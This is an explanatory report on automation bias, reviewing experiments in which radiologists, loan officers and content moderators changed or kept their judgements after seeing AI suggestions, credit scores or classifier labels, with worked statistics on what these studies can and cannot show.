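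A very low override rate can even be the best possible one. Suppose two categories are equally common, both kinds of error are equally harmful, and the classifier and the reviewer err independently, the classifier in 5% of cases and the reviewer in 10%. They will disagree in 14% of cases. If the reviewer is equally confident in all her readings, she should side with the classifier every time, because it is about twice as likely to be right when they disagree. Her override rate would then be zero, the same as that of a colleague who never opened the files. But her review would also add no accuracy. A reviewer improves accuracy only if she has information the classifier lacks or can tell when her own reading is unusually reliable.

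A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are careful, since they can override correct answers. If a classifier makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 cases and reviewers override it 100 times, they may have corrected 100 mistakes or introduced 100 new ones. At least 200 of the classifier's mistakes went uncorrected either way, but the employer can't tell from these figures whether a careful reviewer could have caught them. To find out, the employer would need to know how accurately reviewers judge the same cases without the classifier.

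## What happens to radiologists when the AI is wrong?

Radiology researchers can compare professional judgement with and without AI, which most employers cannot do. They can show the same radiologist the same image with and without an AI's answer, and check both readings against a biopsy, a later scan or the assessment of an expert panel. Several teams have recently used such tests to study the effect of wrong AI output, although the experiment with the most striking figures did not include readings without AI.

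### What appears on the screen

Radiologists commonly sum up a mammogram with a category from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete assessment | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1 | Nothing to report | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign (at most a 2% chance of cancer) | Another look in about six months |
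| 4 | Suspicious (between 2% and 95%) | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer (95% or more) | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already confirmed | Treatment |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* explains that a mammogram's category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis. Some mistakes therefore matter much more than others. Classifying a category 2 breast as category 1 changes nothing for the patient, but classifying a category 3 breast as category 4 usually leads to a biopsy.

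Some AI systems suggest a BI-RADS category, while others mark suspicious areas and score them. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes a display that marks calcifications (small deposits of calcium) with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles, and gives the whole examination a risk level. When this kind of software finds nothing, the radiologist sees a mammogram with no marks, so she has no specific claim to check.

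### Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms

In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, using suggestions from what the radiologists were told was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

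| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA. They did only slightly better than the inexperienced radiologists when the AI's suggestion was right, but more than twice as well when it was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards these suggestions, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

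Both columns of the table describe reading with the AI, on different mammograms. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the beginners' 60-percentage-point gap in accuracy must therefore be the benefit of right suggestions, and some may come from the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions being harder.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read a different set of mammograms without AI. They chose the same category as two experts 46.6% of the time and were within one category 88.6% of the time. If Dratsch's beginners would also have been right about half the time without AI, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and wrong ones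 lowered it by about 30. They would have scored about 62% across the 40 mammograms with the AI, so it would have improved their accuracy overall even though nearly a third of its suggestions were wrong. But if they would have got 70% right without AI, using it lowered their overall accuracy.

The experiment is still good evidence that wrong suggestions influence radiologists. A score of 19.8% is about what someone would get by picking one of five categories at random, so if the suggestions had no influence, the 12 mammograms must have been extraordinarily difficult. But the experiment can't establish how large the effect would be in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the AI was simulated, that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use.

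*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, covers seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations. Depending on the threshold, the pooled proportion of false positives rose from 11% to 72% as that of false negatives fell from 0.12% to 0.02%. At those rates, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see hundreds or thousands of false flags but only one to six cancers that the software had missed, so she would get far more practice at rejecting false flags than at noticing missed cancers.

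It is also unclear whether people defer to the AI because it is a machine. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included a baseline without AI, which Dratsch's experiment lacked. Nine radiologists looked at 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in brain arteries that can burst and cause severe bleeding. They did this once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm on half of the scans.

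Each group of three radiologists made 30 judgements about these false alarms. The table shows how often they rated the spot as certainly not an aneurysm.

| Radiologists | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

The inexperienced radiologists also recommended more follow-up when they used the AI. They asked for an MRI scan for nine of the 30 false alarms without it and for 21 with it. The very experienced group asked for eight scans without it and six with it.

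But the AI also helped the beginners find every aneurysm. Without it, the three readers had made 69% of the possible detections, or about 25 of 36 (12 aneurysms for each reader). The AI therefore led to about 11 more detections, though it also led the readers to ask for 12 unnecessary scans.

The balance would be less favourable in ordinary practice, where aneurysms are much rarer than in the test set. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence at 2%, and cite a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for such software. At those rates, the software would raise about nine false alarms for every aneurysm it correctly flagged. If beginners responded as they did in the experiment, they would ask for roughly 12 extra MRI scans for every extra aneurysm they found. That may be worthwhile if the aneurysm is dangerous, but many small ones never burst.

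The very experienced radiologists showed no change, but there were only three of them, and they may behave differently at work. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. If the AI is wrong, the patient then has an unnecessary examination even though the AI didn't change the radiologist's mind about the scan.

### When the software marks nothing

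Kim and colleagues did not test cases in which the software missed an aneurysm, and many of the readers in their study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned it to miss very few. Experiments in which AI missed cancers suggest that this assumption can be harmful.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read 90 chest X-rays and decide which patients needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the same X-rays in four sessions, on average nearly four months apart. They had no AI in the first session, but in the other three the researchers showed them made-up AI results, including four cancers labelled "normal" and eight healthy patients labelled "abnormal". The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the deception.

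| Session | Missed cancers, when the AI result was "normal" | Unnecessary CT scans, when the AI result was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Each figure for missed cancers comes from only 20 decisions, with five radiologists each reading four cancers. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and 33.0% corresponds to about seven misses and 20.7% to about four. The rise from almost no misses is still convincing, but the differences between the three AI sessions are much less certain, especially as the session with the boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every X-ray three times. The high rate of unnecessary scans in the first session also shows that the eight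 healthy patients had X-rays that looked suspicious to many radiologists anyway. When the AI result was right, the radiologists were more accurate than they had been without it.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a real AI system and included more cancers that the AI missed. Ten experienced readers from the British National Health Service read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with software that marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the software missed the cancer on 14 and marked something harmless on another 14.

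On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader went from finding about ten of them to finding five or six. But the readers did better with the AI on its 14 false alarms, where their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

The readers did not also do worse on the false alarms, which suggests that they weren't simply following the software. A low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software marked three areas, two with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it. Researchers would count the software's marks as a false positive, but a reader who was already worried about the same area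 might take a score of 35 out of 100 as a sign that it was probably harmless.

Alternatively, the readers may have been less inclined to recall anyone in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if they ignored the AI. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without the AI first, and neither could Alberdi's study of earlier detection software. Giving half the readers the AI in the first session would have tested this. A general reluctance to recall probably isn't the whole explanation, because the recall rate fell by about 32 points for the missed cancers and only 18 for the false alarms.

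The mammograms were also very hard to read. Without the AI's help, the typical reader recalled 79% of the healthy women it wrongly flagged but only 71% of the women whose cancers it missed. Readers this unsure of their own judgement have more reason than usual to accept a second opinion.

Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes, which could help show whether they failed to look at the cancers or looked and dismissed them. On the missed cancers, the readers paused their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Over a 25-second reading, that is a difference of less than one pause. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers take this as a sign of reduced search effort. One pause could matter if it would have fallen on the tumour, but an average for the whole image doesn't show where the lost pauses would have fallen.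 Many of the readers may have seen the cancer and decided against recall because the software had not marked it.

Marks can also draw attention away from the rest of the image. In another eye-tracking study of mammography, reported by RSNA (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and focused more on suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* notes the researchers' concern that this could lead to automation bias. Although concentrating on the marked areas is efficient when the cancer is in one of them, radiologists risk missing a cancer elsewhere.

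### Why readers change their answers

Researchers use the term "decision switching" for changing an answer after seeing the AI's output. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied it in 40 qualified radiographers, whose main job is to take X-rays, and 54 student radiographers. Each participant judged three hand or arm examinations from a set of 21. They first answered without AI, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis with a confidence percentage.

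The AI had done well on images in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. Because 12 of the 21 showed no pathology, answering "no pathology" every time would have scored the same. The AI's feedback still made participants more accurate when it was right, except for students on examinations that showed a pathology, but it did not help anyone when it was wrong. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, so at least some of them seem to have noticed that it was poor. However, they were asked after each piece of feedback whether it had changed their mind, which may have made them think about the AI more critically than they would at work.

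To find out why residents changed their minds, Cîrlig and colleagues had ten of them read mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms four weeks later with the AI's findings and their own original answers. The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of those changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' category and 80 moved further away.

The residents chose from three possible reasons for each change:

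| Reason | Changes of category | Changes of confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| The AI showed a finding they had overlooked | 79 (36.6%) | 18 (5.5%) |
| They trusted the AI over their first judgement | 70 (32.4%) | 271 (83.4%) |
| Other or unclear | 67 (31.0%) | 36 (11.1%) |

A resident who notices a lump because the AI marked it has new evidence from the image. If she instead changes her answer because she trusts the AI more than herself, she may not have looked at the image any more carefully, which is closer to automation bias. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and trusting the AI can be reasonable for someone with less than a year's experience of breast imaging.

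More worryingly, the residents' confidence rose much more than their overall accuracy. They felt confident (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) in 70.0% of readings without the AI and 81.3% with it, but their exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. They improved more where it mattered most, in breasts that the experts put in category 4 or 5. The residents also put 72.0% of these in category 4 or 5 without the AI and 82.3% with it, and their false alarms barely changed.

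No group read the mammograms twice without AI, so some of the changes may reflect a second look, but their direction suggests that the AI had some influence. When it found nothing, residents lowered 67 categories and raised 12. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered three. They were also much more likely to change a category if they had been unsure, doing so in 27.0% of readings with an initial confidence of 2, compared with 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. The AI therefore had most influence when residents were unsure, which is when a second opinion could help most but also when they were least able to tell whether the AI was wrong.

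### When experience protects

Experience made the clearest difference in the aneurysm study, where the software marked a spot and the radiologist had to decide what it was. Half of the false alarms were harmless loops in a blood vessel, and the rest were normal features of small arteries. A specialist who has seen hundreds of vessel loops can often recognise one once the software has marked it.

A wrong BI-RADS category can be hard to reject because the boundary between categories 3 and 4 is a matter of judgement. Even an experienced radiologist may think a suggested 4 is as defensible as her own 3. This could explain why the most experienced group in Dratsch's study got fewer than half of the categories right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. However, the study didn't measure their accuracy without AI, so they might have made some of those errors anyway.

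Experience protects radiologists less when the AI fails to mark a cancer, because they have no marked spot to examine. The readers in Taib's study had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed far more of the unmarked cancers with the AI than without it. Povyakalo's tentative finding that earlier detection software hindered the best readers is consistent with this.

Beginners also have better reasons to defer to the software. In the aneurysm study, they found 69% of the aneurysms on their own, while the very experienced radiologists found 94%. But the beginners could not tell the software's true marks from its false ones, so they tended to accept both.

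Small samples make it hard to tell more precisely how experience affects automation bias. Human-AI Coevolution summarises another simulated mammography study in which the least experienced radiologists were again the most susceptible, but the study had only six readers. In a group this small, one unusually cautious or trusting person's results can be mistaken for an effect of training.

### How screening can still find more cancers

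The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the others, with marks on suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the results for the 105,934 participants:

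| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. An interval cancer is one that comes to light between two rounds of screening, after a mammogram that the radiologists had judged clear. The trial used these cancers to estimate what screening had missed:

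sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With the AI this gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

This is much stronger evidence about the overall value of AI than any of the reader experiments, because radiologists were making real decisions about a large number of women. But it doesn't mean the AI never misled them. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software marks 85 of the cancers. The numbers in this table are invented, but the totals are close to MASAI's sensitivity and the row for unmarked cancers is close to what Taib and colleagues found.

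| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85 cancers that the software marks | 63 | 75 |
| 15 cancers that the software misses | 11 | 6 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 81 |

Radiologists find 12 more of the marked cancers and five fewer of the unmarked ones. A trial that counted only the totals would correctly report seven more cancers found, but nobody would know that five women had missed a diagnosis they would otherwise have received. This may not have happened in the MASAI trial, but we can't tell from its overall results.

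To test whether radiologists miss more cancers when the software fails to mark them, researchers could run the software on the mammograms of women who had standard reading. They would then know which cancers the software had missed in both this group and the AI group, and could compare how many of those the radiologists found. But many women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. If radiologists found fewer of the unmarked cancers in that group, the cause might be the lost second reader, the missing marks, or both.

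The interval cancer rate does put a limit on the harm. If the AI had made radiologists overlook many fast-growing cancers, more should have appeared before the next screening. The rate was 12% lower with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Even an 18% increase would mean about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

The same figures do not show how much the extra detection helped patients. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 1.2 may be cancers that radiologists found earlier than they otherwise would have, which could save lives. Some may be cases of overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treating those women would only harm them. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or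 advanced ones (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Germany's PRAIM study examined AI in routine screening without randomly assigning women. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so differences in detection may partly reflect which mammograms they chose, even after statistical adjustment. The software could also raise an alert after a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be normal. Such an alert can catch a missed cancer without influencing the first reading, unless radiologists read less carefully because they expect it.

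A trial's result also applies only while the software performs as it did in the trial. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. In the invented example, if the software began to miss 30 cancers in 100 instead of 15, and radiologists relied on it as much as before, they would find about 74 of the 100, no better than without it. They would see no marks on the mammograms showing the 15 additional cancers it missed.

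## Do lenders defer to a machine's rating of a borrower?

Automation bias is harder to measure in lending than in medicine. A cancer that a radiologist misses is usually found later, but a lender rarely finds out that it wrongly refused someone, because a person who gets no loan has no chance to repay it. Many lenders also require their staff to follow the machine's rating, so an officer who agrees with every score may not be biased.

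### From a score to a decision

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay, using such things as income, existing debts and past payments. The lender then chooses a cut-off. Suppose a loan earns $600 if the borrower repays and costs $5,400 if she defaults. The lender breaks even when:

repayment probability = loss from a default / (loss from a default + profit from a repaid loan)

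Here that is 5,400 / 6,000, or 90%. A lender that cared only about profit would approve applicants above 90% and refuse those below.

Lenders often let software decide the clear cases and send a middle band to a loan officer. For example, the software might approve everyone rated above 95%, refuse everyone below 80% and pass the rest to an officer, recommending approval for anyone above a cut-off within that band and refusal for anyone below it. The officer can override either recommendation.

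The officer's own knowledge is most likely to change which decision is right when the applicant is in the middle band. An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying has odds of about 5.7 to 1, and the lender needs odds of at least 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the officer should approve him if she has evidence that is at least 1.6 times as likely to come from someone who will repay as from someone who won't. For an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, the evidence would have to be at least six times as likely.

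### What the officer knows, and what she is paid for

Lenders use the term soft information for what an officer learns that others would find hard to verify. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) gives an example from Colombia, where small firms have no audited accounts. An officer there may estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. Suppliers that let business customers pay later also learn from dealing with them. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) quotes a customer who promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms". A supplier who knows that customer well may find this reassuring, but someone who couldn't pay might write the same thing.

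Loan officers seem to be most useful when decisions draw on soft information. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the decision after receiving an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit over what the AI's recommendations would have earned when the decisions drew on more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

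Such conflicts often come from performance targets. An officer whose bonus depends on how many loans they make has a reason to approve doubtful applicants, while one who has to answer for every default has a reason to refuse them. Either may follow or override a score without having any opinion about its accuracy.

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, suggests that human discretion can reduce a lender's profit. Loans decided by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans that went through the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human decisions got worse as loans became riskier and more complex. The gap was also wider around thresholds where employees' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. The experiment compared human decisions with an algorithm's, so it doesn't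 show how far people defer to an algorithm.

Officers may also be able to change the information used to calculate a score. The slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite research by Berg and colleagues on loan officers' incentives to manipulate an applicant's recorded information to get a loan approved. If an employer counted only overrides, an officer who did this would appear to agree with the score every time.

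### When the employer requires agreement

Costello, Down and Mehta tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation. The lenders were 428 suppliers that sold goods on credit to nearly 500,000 business customers. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit.

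Before the experiment, many of the suppliers' credit staff could not freely reject these recommendations. Some had to follow them strictly, some could make small changes, and others needed a senior manager's approval. Many also had to attach the Credit2B report to each loan as part of the approval process. Someone who lent the recommended amount under these rules may still have thought it was wrong.

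In November 2018 the researchers randomly gave about half the suppliers a slider on the Credit2B website, which let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Moving the slider changed the report, so staff could use their own judgement and still have the document their employer required. The researchers then compared how lending changed in the two groups.

- The gap between the amount lent and the recommended limit grew 18% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it.
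- Late payments fell 13% more for suppliers with the slider.
- The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had the least information. For public companies and for private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference to late payments.
- With customers that had many other suppliers, the slider made late payments worse.

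The last result may not have been a mistake, because suppliers with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders. They may have accepted more risk to win business from competitors. The model predicted only late payment, so a supplier could fully trust its prediction and still have good reason to lend more than it recommended.

If more freedom to depart from the recommendations reduced late payments, the suppliers had probably been relying on them too much for some customers. However, their employers' rules, automation bias, or both could have caused this over-reliance. The slider came with an email, a webinar and a banner encouraging people to use their own knowledge, which might have made them think harder about recommendations they had always been free to reject.

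There are other reasons for caution. The researchers could follow payments for only two months, and they did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. They also could not see how people moved the slider, so they inferred it from the amount each customer owed. A customer who simply ordered less than its limit would look like a departure from the recommendation. (Costello was on Credit2B's advisory board, which the paper discloses.)

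*The Power of Disagreement*, a more recent field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and his colleagues, studied loan officers who evaluated loans with an algorithm's help. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

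This is closer to evidence of automation bias, because a reminder to be critical should have helped little if officers were already weighing each recommendation carefully. But the reminder may also make officers read the whole application more carefully, which could improve their decisions even without AI. Giving the same reminder to officers who work without recommendations would help separate the two effects.

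An employer could run a similar test on its own rules. Suppose its officers follow 98% of recommendations when an override needs a manager's signature, and 91% when it doesn't. The signature then accounts for about seven percentage points of their agreement. The remaining 91% could still be automation bias, independent agreement or a mixture of the two. (The EU's highest court considered a related question in its SCHUFA judgment, about when a credit score amounts to the decision itself.)

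### Deciding before the score appears

Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar's experiment in Colombia recorded what lenders decided before they saw a score. The lenders worked at BancaMia, a bank whose average loan was below $1,300. A committee that included the loan officer and the branch manager considered each application. If its members couldn't decide, they could refer it to a regional manager or send the officer to collect more information.

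The bank had developed a new credit score, and the researchers tested it at eight branches for four months. They randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures. In the first, the committee used the file as usual, without the score. In the second, it saw the score from the start. In the third, it made a provisional decision, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards, and could then revise that decision.

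The committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing the score. This is evidence against strong deference, but it wasn't a demanding test. The score was based on the same information as the file, so the committees learned little from it. They also refused very few applications, because officers had already screened out weak applicants, so there may have been few cases in which the score suggested a different decision. And people who have just agreed on a decision with their manager may be reluctant to reverse it a minute later.

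The comparison between the second and third procedures is more informative. If the score had anchored the committees or led them to skip the file, they should have made worse decisions when they saw it from the start. Paravisini and Schoar found no difference in loan amounts or default rates between the two.

The score also made the committees work harder. They spent more time on each application when they had a score, and the share of applications they left undecided fell by more than 40%. In the third procedure, three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before the committees had seen the score. The score could not have informed those decisions, so the prospect of seeing it must have changed how the committees worked. Paravisini and Schoar suggest, as one explanation, that committee members worry about their reputations and that a score gives them a simple summary to point to if a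 loan goes wrong.

This is the opposite of the effort-saving that researchers often use to explain automation bias. But officers who want a score to protect them from blame could also defer to it in a bank where officers disagree with scores more often. If a high-scoring applicant defaults, the officer who approved the loan can point to the score, whereas an officer who approved a low-scoring applicant can defend the decision only with her own judgement.

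Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar branches that had not introduced the score. Defaults fell and profits per loan rose in the branches with the score, so there was no sign that the committees had begun to neglect soft information. The comparison is more credible because the bank did not choose which branches took part, but the group was small and the researchers had not selected it at random.

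### Bankers who largely ignored the AI

The largest of these experiments on individual professionals found that they relied too little on AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

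The borrowers were 528 members of the public who had played a game. Each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which an imaginary project turned into 300 units. They could return any amount from 0 to 300. Later, each banker chose one person to lend to from each of 12 pairs of these borrowers. The bankers saw each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their own pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned.

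The researchers randomly divided the bankers into three groups. One had no AI. Another had a "generic" AI that used all six characteristics and favoured men and Germans. The third had a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. The AI graded each characteristic and gave an overall grade, so the bankers could see which borrower it recommended and why.

| Bankers | Average returned by the borrowers they chose | Average returned by the borrowers the AI recommended |
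|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |

Borrowers returned 108 on average, so the bankers did no better than by choosing at random, with or without the AI. They would have earned more by always following it. But across both professions, even when the AI's recommendation was strongest, people chose the recommended person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

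Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The figures show under-reliance on average. But the AI's grades still influenced the professionals' choices after the researchers allowed for the characteristics that the professionals could see for themselves.

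That influence was enough to carry the AI's biases into people's decisions. Without AI, the bankers and human resources staff together tended to favour women. The generic AI moved their choices towards men, especially among male participants, and also towards Germans. The fair AI removed the gender difference. Participants given the generic AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate. People overseeing an AI can therefore reject most of its useful advice and still absorb some of its bias.

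The experiment is weaker evidence about how bankers treat real credit scores. The borrowers had no obligation to repay and no credit record to protect, so the amount they returned reflected their generosity more than their ability to pay. A banker's experience may have been little help in predicting it. The AI may also look better in the table than it would with new borrowers, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 people and did not test it on others.

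The bankers also had no way to learn how good the AI was. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes standards that Ben Green and Yiling Chen proposed for judging whether people use an algorithm well. One is that people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, and the bankers did not. Another is that people should be able to judge their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and rely on the algorithm accordingly. That is hard without finding out who repaid, and participants later complained that they were not told.

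Participants who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than other participants to have followed its recommendations. A bank that surveyed its loan officers about their trust in a score might therefore learn very little about how they use it.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards and found that they tended to put their employer's instructions ahead of their own view of fairness. One finance professional said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". The experiment had no employer giving instructions, so bankers who ignored the AI there might follow it at work. Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

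Direct evidence of automation bias among loan officers is therefore limited. Costello's lenders were suppliers, the Colombian committees made very small loans using a score that gave them little new information, and the European bankers made their decisions in a game. Of the three experiments, only the Colombian one recorded lenders' decisions both before and after they saw the machine's rating, and those lenders almost never changed their minds in either direction.

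### The refusals that nobody can check

Even a perfect record of what officers thought before and after seeing a score would not show how often the score led them to refuse someone who would have repaid. A lender sees every default among the people it approves, but if it refuses 1,000 applicants and 150 of them would have repaid, it can't tell which 150. If an officer meant to approve one of them but changed her mind after seeing a low score, nobody could count that as a negative consultation, because nobody would know that the applicant would have repaid.

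Refusing all 1,000 may still be the right policy. With the profit and loss in the earlier example, approving them all would earn $90,000 from the 150 who would repay and lose $4.59 million on the others. Refusing the 150 is a costly mistake only if somebody could have told them apart from the rest.

Suppose an officer knows 50 of the applicants well and overrides the score to approve them. If 47 repay and three default, the lender earns $28,200 and loses $16,200, a profit of $12,000. Her manager can see three defaults that following the score would have prevented, but neither of them can see the other 103 people who would have repaid. An officer who expects to be judged on defaults will learn to follow low scores, however good her own judgement is.

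When a loan officer approves someone with a low score, the lender can check her judgement by seeing whether the borrower repays. If she refuses someone with a high score, there is no loan to check. An officer with a groundless suspicion of some kind of customer could therefore act on it for years without seeing any evidence against it.

The model has the same problem, since developers normally train it on people who received loans. Even a good officer's decisions can skew it. In the example, 94% of the low-scoring applicants she approved repaid, compared with 15% of all 1,000. If developers retrained the model on her 50 borrowers without accounting for how she chose them, it would greatly overestimate how likely low-scoring applicants are to repay.

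The experiment with European bankers avoided this problem because everyone in the pool of borrowers had already decided how much to return, so the researchers could compare the people each banker chose with the people she turned down. A real lender could get similar information by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. In the example, 100 such loans would lose about $450,000, but loans a tenth of the size would lose about $45,000. BancaMia makes very small loans to risky borrowers to find out whether they repay. However, someone who repays a very small loan might not be able to repay a full-sized one.

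Lenders that share records can also check whether a refused applicant pays other creditors. Credit2B's suppliers report every customer's payments each month, so its records may show that a firm one supplier refused went on to pay another on time. This is useful evidence that the refusal was wrong, but not proof, because the firm might not have been able to pay the second supplier if it had also owed money to the first.

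## Do content moderators defer to a classifier's label?

It is hard to tell when a moderator has wrongly deferred to a classifier, because even when a social media company reviews a removed post again, the reviewers may disagree about whether it broke the rules. Much of the experimental evidence also comes from crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, rather than from professional moderators.

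### From a post to a decision

On Facebook and Instagram, a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Separate software then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer. Meta has more than 15,000 reviewers, according to its *Detecting violations*, and software ranks the posts waiting for them. Meta says the ranking depends on how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Most other posts stay up without review unless a user reports them, and software also handles some of those reports.

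The software deletes many of the obvious violations and sends reviewers the harder cases, where a post's meaning is unclear or depends on context.

A moderator knows at least that something put the post in her queue. Her screen may also show a suggested policy category (such as harassment), a score or highlighted words. In its account of its ranking, Meta doesn't say whether reviewers see the estimated likelihood of a violation. Google researchers Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) put the time for one decision at seconds to minutes in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*.

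Many removals involve no moderator. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, Social Media Today reports. That leaves about six million removals in which a moderator could have deferred to a classifier. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a similar, phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people will still make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account.

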